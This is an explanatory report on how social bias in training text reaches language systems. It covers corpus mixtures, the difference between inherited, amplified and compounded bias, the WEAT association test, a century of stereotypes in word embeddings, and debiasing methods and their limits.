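# How combining biased text sources affects bias and discrimination in language systems

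## How language systems pick up social bias from text

Language systems are programs that learn to translate, answer questions, rank documents or write prose by training on large collections of text. People wrote most of that text, and it contains their stereotypes and other habits of describing one another, which the systems tend to reproduce. Social bias here means a systematic difference in how a system describes, scores or treats people according to group, such as gender or race.

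Occupations give the plainest example, because researchers can count how often a job title appears near gendered words. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues searched for the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted how often words such as "he" and "she" appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%. They then gave neutral opening phrases about each job to OLMo 7B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on Dolma, and had it continue the text. The model's gender proportions closely followed those in Dolma, with a slightly stronger male lean. Versions of the model trained further as assistants wrote about women more often but still matched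 men and women to stereotyped jobs. Other models behave similarly. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, wrote "she" in over 45% of its completions for female-stereotyped occupations and "he" in under 4%.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them under a male or female name, and then score each résumé from 1 to 100. The women on these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less relevant experience, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Scores rose with the applicant's age, and rose faster for men, so older men scored highest, although young women outscored young men. An employer who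 sorted applicants by such a score would read the older men's résumés first.

Thaler and colleagues could inspect the training text but did not look beyond the prose the model produced. Guilbeault and colleagues examined the scores applicants received but did not trace them to any particular text. Neither study therefore shows directly that bias in training text affects applicants' scores, though this is a reasonable inference.

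Developers usually train language systems on many collections of text. A common worry is that the stereotypes in each collection add up, making the system discriminate more than it would if trained on any one of them. That claim needs testing, and so do two alternatives. The biases of collections that lean in different directions may partly cancel out, and a combination may produce a bias that none of its parts contained.

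### Corpora, training stages and mixtures

A corpus is a collection of text that developers use to train a language system. Where they combine several corpora, each one is a source. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other in a corpus, "near" being a matter of choice: within a few words, in the same sentence, in the same document. From such counts one can work out how far a corpus links an occupation to women:

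female share = female words ÷ (female words + male words), counted in the texts that mention the occupation.

A share of 0.5 is an even split, and "homemaker" has a share of 0.848 in Dolma. The measure is crude because a pronoun near an occupation may refer to someone else. In "The nurse thanked him for waiting," for example, "him" does not indicate the nurse's gender. Over thousands of sentences, though, the counts reflect which gender usually appears in which role.

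In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a typical modern model processes a very large body of general text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does in the text, the most accurate prediction gives "he" the higher probability. The procedure is working as designed, because it rewards the model for matching the text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

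In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of a later model from the same institute, which makes it a useful example. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage added 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and a third trained the model on long documents. Post-training of the assistant had three steps: fine-tuning on example requests and responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers, many of which a program can check.

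Even the first stage drew on six sources. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture as a list of weights, none below zero, that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from a given source. With sources P₁ to Pₙ and weights k₁ to kₙ, the model trains on

P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ.

The developer separately decides how many tokens to draw in total. This total and the weights determine how often a small source must repeat.

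The simplest rule weights each source in proportion to its size. Another gives every source the same weight. Temperature-based sampling lies between the two. It raises each source's proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two sources hold 90% and 10% of the text, setting T = 3.33, the value that Chen and colleagues list for the multilingual model XLM-R, raises the smaller source's share of the training text from 10% to about 34%.

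The Olmo 3 team used a more elaborate method. It trained many small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict how any mixture would perform on a set of test tasks, and chose the weights with the best predicted average. The table shows the chosen weights. The weight for web text comes from *SwaFlow* (2026), a later project that reuses the mixture.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Weight |
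|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | about 8 trillion | about 4.5 trillion | 76.07% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
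| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Code makes up about 1.5% of the available text but nearly 7% of the training text, because the model trained on the average code token three times. A source's influence can therefore be far out of proportion to its size. The team weighted the sources for performance on the test tasks and did not include how the text portrays any group in the quantity it optimised, so any effect the mixture had on social bias was a side effect.

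### Inherited, amplified and compounded bias

Suppose that 30% of the gendered words around an occupation in the training text are female. A model that makes 30% of its characters in that job women has inherited the bias of its data. If it makes only 20% of them women, it shows bias amplification, which is bias beyond what the training data contain. (How to measure the excess is a question of its own.)

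Measuring compounding requires comparing a model trained on combined sources with models trained on each source alone. For example, if a model trained on source A scores 2 on a bias scale where 0 means equal treatment, and one trained on source B scores 6, a model trained on equal parts of both might be expected to score near the average of 4. The combination compounds bias in the weak sense if the combined model scores above that average, such as 5, and in the strong sense if it scores above both single-source models, such as 7.

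The two senses differ greatly in practice. At a score of 5, a developer who started with only B has still reduced the bias by adding A. Only the strong sense fits the claim that biases multiply.

For the comparison to be valid, the average should be weighted by each source's share of the mixture. If B supplies nine tenths of the text, the expected score is 5.6, so a result of 5.5 shows no compounding. The total amount of text should also be the same for all three models, since a model trained on A and B together has usually been trained on more text than a model trained on only one of them, and its score may differ for that reason alone.

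### Where bias enters

Text is one entry point among several. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, follow a system through its construction and find five places where bias can get in. (They use "source" for a stage of the work, not for a corpus.)

Social bias begins with the choice of data. Many tools that analyse grammar were trained on newspaper text from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by white, middle-aged, educated men. These tools are worse at basic tasks such as identifying nouns and verbs when the writer is under 35 or belongs to an ethnic minority. This bias comes from having too little of some people's language in the corpus, rather than from stereotypes.

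Annotation, in which people label text so that a system can learn from the labels, can also introduce bias. Annotators who do not know how a community talks may label harmless banter as hate speech. Input representations, the numerical form in which a system receives text, are another source of bias. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, carry stereotypes from the large text collections used to produce them, even when the smaller dataset for the task is balanced and well labelled.

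The fourth source of bias is the model itself. Training rewards correct predictions however the model arrives at them, so if every positive example comes from a female author, the model can use the author's gender as a shortcut. Models also produce answers when the input lacks the information needed. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both men and women, yet a translation system may turn two sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". The last source is research design, where the main problem is the field's concentration on English. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and researchers had no grammatically annotated corpus for about two thirds of them, a shortage that a later international project addressed.

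Hovy and Prabhumoye write that these biases "compound" into severe differences in performance between groups of users, meaning that problems from several stages add up. They do not compare a combined system with its separate sources, so their remark is not evidence of compounding in either sense defined above.

Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, argue that most types of bias originate in corpora. Any training set is a selection of existing text, and every document has some social slant, so the selection shifts the model's behaviour. Training on the entire web would not solve this, because the web's text is also biased. Their main example is Wikipedia, where 87% of editors are men, more than half give English as their primary language, and articles on sport, music and places far outnumber those on literature or economics. Fine-tuning adds a second selection,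 and they argue that even an unbiased model would pick up the slant of a fine-tuning set taken largely from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The argument is persuasive within limits, but the article's evidence is mostly illustrative. Most of it is offensive completions by three models, each picked from five attempts. These show that the biases exist, but not where they came from. Navigli and colleagues themselves say it is surprisingly hard to trace a single biased output to its source. Wikipedia's editors also have less direct influence than they once did, at least in a mixture that gives Wikipedia a weight of 0.04%. Thaler and colleagues found a close match between corpus and output, which is better evidence for the argument because a pretrained model has hardly any other way to learn who works as a carpenter.

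After pretraining, a model's gender bias follows the bias in its training text less closely. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, 2026) had the smaller Olmo 3 model write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender, and repeated this after each step of post-training. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data do not explain the first increase, because female-coded words outnumber male-coded ones in them by only 7.7% and mentions of the 15 occupations lean male.

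The order of the occupations stayed the same, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. In this model, post-training raised the number of women across occupations but did not remove the stereotypes. Word counts are a crude summary of a dataset, and the cause may still be some subtler feature of the text. But for one model family and 15 jobs, the obvious statistics of the corpus did not predict even the direction of the change.

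### Harm, and the meaning of "bias"

Researchers divide the resulting harms into two kinds. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. An allocative harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, so that members of a group get fewer jobs, loans or services. A story generator that makes every nurse a woman can cause representational harm without affecting anyone's pay. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model caused representational harm by inventing younger and less experienced women. It also gave the highest scores to older men, which would become an allocative harm once an employer acted on those scores.

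Research has often failed to separate different kinds of bias. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many did not explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. The papers used "racial bias" to describe word embeddings that place African American names closer to unpleasant words, sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate African American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, while the third affects the people writing it. Thirty of the papers cited allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite hypothetical, unmeasured effects on résumé screening as their motivation.

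The survey predates today's chatbots, and researchers have since tested hiring decisions directly, but its warning still applies to the claim about combined sources. If a mixture of corpora raises a stereotype score in an experiment, that is evidence of a change in representation. Separate evidence is needed to show that anyone loses a job as a result. Blodgett and colleagues add that representational harms matter in their own right and are worth studying even without a link to hiring.

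Definitions of "bias" also vary. Navigli and colleagues reserve "social bias" for prejudices, stereotypes and discriminatory attitudes. Hovy and Prabhumoye mean a mismatch between an ideal distribution and the actual one, so researchers must specify the ideal. This report defines bias as a systematic difference by group, which deliberately leaves open whether a given difference is unjust, since that needs an argument in each case. This definition also needs a baseline. Suppose women make up 30% of an occupation's workforce, 20% of its members in the training text, and 25% of the characters the model gives that occupation. The model under-represents women relative to the workforce, and more so relative to an even split, but over-represents them relative to its training text.

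## How word embeddings encode stereotypes

Word embeddings are lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent words. A program learns them from a corpus, giving similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. In the 2010s, developers of search engines and text classifiers often used pre-trained embeddings. Current language models learn their own internal vectors, but the older embeddings are still the easiest place to see how a stereotype passes from text into a system, because their training is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

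### From contexts to vectors

GloVe, a widely used method, starts by counting. The program moves through the corpus word by word and records which other words stand within a set distance, for instance eight words on either side. This gives a very large table in which Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appeared near word i, with some weighting. The program then gives every word two vectors of random numbers, one for the word itself (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (u). In the form that Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, set out, it adjusts these numbers step by step until, as nearly as possible,

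wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ.

The dot product wᵢ · uⱼ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The offsets bᵢ and cⱼ are single learned numbers that account for much of the effect of a word being common. Errors on frequent word pairs count more than errors on rare ones, up to a cap.

Suppose "she" often appears near both "nurse" and "woman". For a good fit, the vectors for "nurse" and "woman" each need a large dot product with the neighbour vector for "she". Training therefore pushes both vectors in the same direction, and they end up close together even if no sentence in the corpus states that nurses are women.

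The other common method, word2vec, reaches a similar result by training a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. As *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* explains, word2vec processes the corpus one window at a time, while GloVe uses counts from the whole corpus.

A small invented example shows how co-occurrence counts become distances. Each row is a word, each column is a context word, and each cell is the number of times the two occur together.

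| | she | he | salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| man | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| nurse | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| engineer | 15 | 45 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 120 | 400 |

Raw counts favour common words, so researchers often convert them to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

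PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) ÷ (P(w) × P(c))].

A PMI of 0 means that two words are unrelated, and a PMI of 1 means that they occur together twice as often as they would by chance. "Nurse" and "she" account for 45 of the 400 co-occurrences, a probability of 0.1125. If the words were unrelated, the probability would be 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.286, which gives a PMI of 0.363. The PMI of "nurse" and "he" is negative, and a common variant, positive PMI, replaces negative values with zero. With positive PMI, the vectors are (0.363, 0, 0.415) for "nurse", (0, 0.363, 0.415) for "engineer", (0.778, 0, 0) for "woman" and (0, 0.778, 0) for "man".

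Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Here "nurse" has a cosine of 0.66 with "woman" and 0 with "man", while "engineer" has the reverse. "Nurse" and "engineer" have a cosine of 0.57 with each other because both appear near "salary". The table contains no count of "nurse" next to "woman", so their similarity comes entirely from the other words they both appear near.

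Real embeddings compress far more. One widely used set of GloVe vectors has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million tokens, too few to store every count separately, so training has to rely on patterns that many words share. Directions in the space also come to carry meaning. The step from "England" to "London" is roughly parallel to the step from "France" to "Paris". Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that the same arithmetic pairs "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

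### The Word Embedding Association Test

Single analogies are easy to cherry-pick. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) instead devised a statistical test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people respond faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

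It needs four lists of words. Two of equal size, X and Y, hold the targets, such as eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on). The other two, A and B, hold the attributes, such as career words ("executive", "salary", "office") and family words ("home", "parents", "wedding"). Each target word w gets an association score, its average cosine with the A words minus its average cosine with the B words:

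s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

The WEAT effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and finds the share of splits that produce a larger difference than the original lists. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits. If fewer than 1% of them produce a larger difference, the p-value is below 0.01.

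The effect size cannot exceed 2, so combining two corpora that each have an effect size of 1.5 cannot produce one of 3, however much the stereotypes strengthen. Even if every X word had one identical score and every Y word another, the standard deviation would be half the gap between those scores or slightly more. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and widening every gap between word scores tenfold would leave it unchanged.

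Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a web corpus of 840 billion tokens, and repeated it on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, including a field experiment in which employers received identical résumés under different names. The table gives the effect sizes for seven of their tests.

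| Target words | Attribute words | GloVe, web text | word2vec, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American, African American names (psychology list) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| European American, African American names (résumé list) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
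| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All the web-text results are statistically significant. In the web-text embedding, European American names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do, and the separation is about as clear as the one between flowers and insects. The gender results are nearly the same in the news embedding, but the race and age results change, and the age effect disappears. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the differences to the smaller news corpus, in which many of the names are rare and their vectors noisy. This is plausible, but the two embeddings also use different algorithms, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of the algorithm.

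The team also scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each word's vector lay to female words than to male ones, and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For names that both men and women have, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. So the test partly picks up accurate information about the world. But using an accurate association can still be unfair, as when a recruiter's software ranks a female applicant lower for an engineering post because most engineers are men.

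### A century of American text

If embeddings reflect society this closely, embeddings of old text should reflect the society of its time. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They used embeddings that other researchers had trained on books and a corpus of historical American English, with a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They added word2vec vectors from Google News for the present day and trained their own embeddings on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

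For each group, the study averaged the vectors of words that represent that group, such as "she", "daughter" and "woman", or 20 common Asian surnames. It then measured the straight-line distance from an occupation or adjective to each group's average. The bias of a word is its distance from the men's average minus its distance from the women's, so a positive figure means the word lies closer to the women's average. The study left out Black Americans because the surname method failed for them, as their most common surnames overlap heavily with those of white Americans.

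In the Google News vectors, the gender bias of occupations accounted for half of the variation in women's share of the jobs (an r² of 0.499, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women had a bias near zero. The fit was weaker in the historical embeddings, with an r² as low as 0.123 in some decades, and in every decade occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to men. However, the average bias across occupations moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered those jobs.

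Some of the remaining variation, which employment figures did not explain, reflected stereotypes in the news corpus. Garg and colleagues had ratings from online workers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. They removed whatever the employment figures could explain from both the ratings and the embedding bias, and what remained still correlated at 0.811. When people rated a job as more feminine than its workforce would predict, its embedding also tended to be more female than predicted.

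The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed. They included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. The largest change from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", gradually became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend.

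Associations with Asian surnames changed more dramatically. In 1910, the closest adjectives included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", so one stereotype had replaced another. The associations shifted sharply in the 1960s, when the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 allowed more Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s. The link to employment was much weaker than for gender. In the Google News vectors, an occupation's association with Asian surnames explained less than 7% of the variation in Asian Americans' share of occupations. The embeddings were more closely linked to surveys from 1933 and 1969 that asked Princeton students which traits they associated with Chinese people. Changes in the students' answers explained nearly half of the variation in how the matching adjectives' associations changed, though only about a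 dozen traits could be compared.

These are correlations, and published text in 1910 did not come from a cross-section of Americans. But the study does show that the date of a corpus matters. A developer who pools old books with recent news mixes different stereotypes of the same group and different strengths of the same stereotype.

### Tracing a score to documents

Garg and colleagues compared whole corpora, while Brunet and colleagues studied how individual documents contribute to bias. They defined a document's contribution as the WEAT effect size of an embedding trained on the full corpus minus the effect size of one trained without that document. Computing this directly for their *New York Times* corpus would require training a new embedding for each of its 1.4 million articles.

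They found a shortcut in the way GloVe works. The table of co-occurrence counts for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts. The method then estimates how the vectors would shift in response, holding the neighbour vectors and offsets fixed. With those fixed, each word's vector depends only on its own row of counts, and only the WEAT words that appear in the document need a new estimate. (Counts also add when a developer pools two corpora. The vectors do not, since they depend on logarithms of the counts.)

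To check the estimates, the team removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings. Predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setting. In an embedding trained on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles, the association of science with male words and arts with female words had an effect size of 0.957. Removing the ten articles that the method ranked highest cut the effect size by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simpler method, based on positive PMI, cut it by only 4%. Removing 100 of the top-ranked articles reversed the association, so that science words lay closer to female words. In the *New York Times*, where the initial effect size was 1.14, removing 0.07% of the articles was enough to reverse the association. Removing articles at random almost never made a significant difference, even when 10,000 were removed.

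The result also held for word2vec. Removing the 10,000 articles that had contributed most to the GloVe score, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors were as accurate on analogies as before.

Many of the influential articles are unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the score, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. An article on the pay and recognition of women in astronomy lowered it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, which confirms that embeddings pick up stereotypes from words that appear in similar contexts as well as from words that appear together. The article that lowered the score most was a report on the risks of hormone therapy, which does little to challenge the idea that scientists are men.

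Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few contexts, so a handful of documents can move it a long way, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. Rarer words moved further when documents were removed. Much of the reversal in scores therefore probably comes from the fragility of the test, though it could also mean that a tiny part of a newspaper accounts for most of its gender stereotype. A second bias measure also responded to the removals, but it used the same word lists and so has the same weakness.

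### Limits of the test

A WEAT score can change with the set of words used in the test. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested seven ready-made embeddings with a lexicon of 3,623 positive and negative words, compared with about 50 in a typical WEAT. Most of the embeddings placed negative words closer to given names popular among African Americans, consistent with the earlier finding. When he used general terms for ethnic groups instead of names, some embeddings were neutral and others were biased in different directions. Most embeddings placed positive words closer to words for women than to words for men, although five of the seven were near neutral when he used given names.

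This does not contradict the career and family result, since a corpus can describe women warmly and still associate them with the home. But it does make "biased against women" too coarse a description of any single test result. Rozado also dropped a random quarter of the words that defined each group and got almost the same results. The choice of near-synonyms therefore matters much less than whether a test uses names or group labels, or whether it measures associations with pleasantness or careers.

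One response is to let a program choose the tests. The algorithm in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) takes an embedding and a list of names, finds groups of names whose vectors show parallel patterns of association, and generates WEATs from them without anyone specifying race or gender. To test other languages, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed countries*, a study of 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 from Common Crawl, each in a single language, relied largely on translations of the English word lists. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* (2021) notes that grammatical gender complicates the test. In a language where every noun is masculine or feminine, a word for a science may lie near "she" because the noun is feminine.

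Even with a well-chosen word list, WEAT measures only associations between vectors. This makes it an intrinsic measure, one taken inside a system's representations, whereas an extrinsic measure assesses the results of a task. In a 2016 draft of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues sketched how bias in the vectors might affect a task. They described a program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word's vector is. It would score a review higher if it mentioned an actor with a European American name than if the same review had an African American name. They called this program a straw man and did not build it. A real classifier also learns from labelled reviews, and that training could weaken or strengthen the effect of names. The draft also cites a laboratory study in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how well they cooperated with others,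 so the link between associations and treatment of others is uncertain in people too.

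## Removing bias from word embeddings

A word embedding stores each word as a vector of numbers, so a developer can try to remove a stereotype by editing the vectors, without changing the corpus or retraining. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known method, hard debiasing, which estimates a single direction in the vector space that represents gender and removes it from every word that ought to be neutral. The team developed the method on word2vec vectors from Google News, keeping 26,377 common words and phrases. Professional journalists wrote much of that corpus, so one might have hoped it would contain little gender bias.

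### Finding the gender direction

The team first checked whether the vectors contained stereotypes that people would recognise. A program searched for pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he":

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten US crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) rated each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least half of the workers found 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen–king". A majority judged 29 pairs, or 19%, to be gender stereotypes, including "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon".

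The analogy in the paper's title comes from an older procedure, which takes the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the nearest word. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the standard code cannot return any of the three input words. When they removed this rule, the answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The pair search has a similar restriction, because a word paired with itself has no difference to measure and scores 0. Analogies therefore exaggerate the bias, though Nissim and colleagues agree that it exists. The positions of occupations on the line from "she" to "he" are better evidence because they involve no such rule. These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and at 0.81 with the positions in GloVe vectors trained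 on web text.

One pair of words is a noisy guide to gender, since "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and subtracted each pair's average from both of its words. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction accounted for most of the variation, and they adopted it as the gender direction g, a vector of length 1. The direct bias of an embedding is then

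direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)| over the words w that should be neutral.

For 327 occupation words it came to 0.08.

### Neutralise and equalise

Hard debiasing has two steps, and every vector has length 1 before and after them. The first, neutralising, subtracts a word's component along g and restores its length:

w ← (w − (w · g)g) ÷ ‖w − (w · g)g‖.

Some words, such as "mother", should keep their gender. The team picked 218 of these by hand using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million entries in the full embedding. They treated all other words as neutral.

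The second step, equalising, takes pairs such as "she" and "he" and makes their vectors identical except along g. If μ is the average of the pair and ν = μ − (μ · g)g is the part of that average with no gender component, then

w ← ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g,

with a plus for the word further towards the female end and a minus for the other.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why both steps are needed. Let g = (1, 0), so that the first number is a word's gender component and the second is everything else.

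| | nurse | she | he | cos(nurse, she) | cos(nurse, he) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Neutralised | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Neutralised and equalised | (0, 1) | (0.714, 0.7) | (−0.714, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising changes "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), then rescales it to (0, 1) to restore its length. This leaves "nurse" closer to "he", which has the larger second number. To equalise "he" and "she", we take their average, (0.1, 0.7), and drop the gender component to get ν = (0, 0.7). We then give each word a new gender component of size √(1 − 0.49) = 0.714, positive for "she" and negative for "he", so that both have length 1. "Nurse" is now equally close to both.

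Equalising also erases legitimate differences. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a program using equalised vectors loses that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that kept the vectors closer to the originals but removed less of the bias.

After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The number of appropriate pairs hardly changed. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors produced "nurse" and the debiased ones "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

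The debiasing method itself partly explains the fall from 19% to 6%. Once "she" and "he" are equalised, they differ only along g. Two neutralised words do not differ along g, so no pair of them can score above 0. The stereotyped pairs that remained, such as "hostess–bartender" and "ballerina–dancer", all contain a word from the gender-specific list.

A stereotype can also link two gender-neutral words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced them. They offered this only as an encouraging example, because nobody knows how similar "receptionist" and "softball" should be.

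*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, removing a direction in this way is equivalent to training on a corpus in which the male and female words of the chosen pairs are interchangeable. One condition is that the vectors reproduce the corpus statistics exactly, which real embeddings do not. The proof also covers only the chosen pairs, so an incomplete list leaves traces of gender behind.

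### Confining gender to one number

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, changed the training instead. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves the last number of each vector for gender and adds two terms to GloVe's objective. The first separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition in that last number. The second penalises any gender component in the remaining numbers of neutral words. A developer can then keep the last number where gender matters, such as in a medical application, and delete it elsewhere.

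Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", the pronoun refers to the CEO, and it should still do so if "he" becomes "she". The team trained the same system with different vectors and compared its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with its scores on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender reversed. These are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds.

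| Vectors | Fits stereotype | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap and lowered scores on an ordinary coreference test by at most 0.6 points. This is the clearest evidence that editing vectors can make a system treat men and women more equally, though the remaining gap is large.

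### What survives debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that both methods mostly hide the bias. The methods define a word's bias as its component along the gender direction and remove that component. But neutral words keep nearly all their similarity to one another, so words with the same stereotype stay close together in the embedding.

Adding a third dimension to the invented example shows how. Suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "engineer" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine of "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.87, and that of "nurse" and "engineer" is −0.36. Neutralising all three words removes their gender component and changes the cosines to 0.80 and 0. A program that groups words by similarity would still put "nurse" with "receptionist" and far from "engineer".

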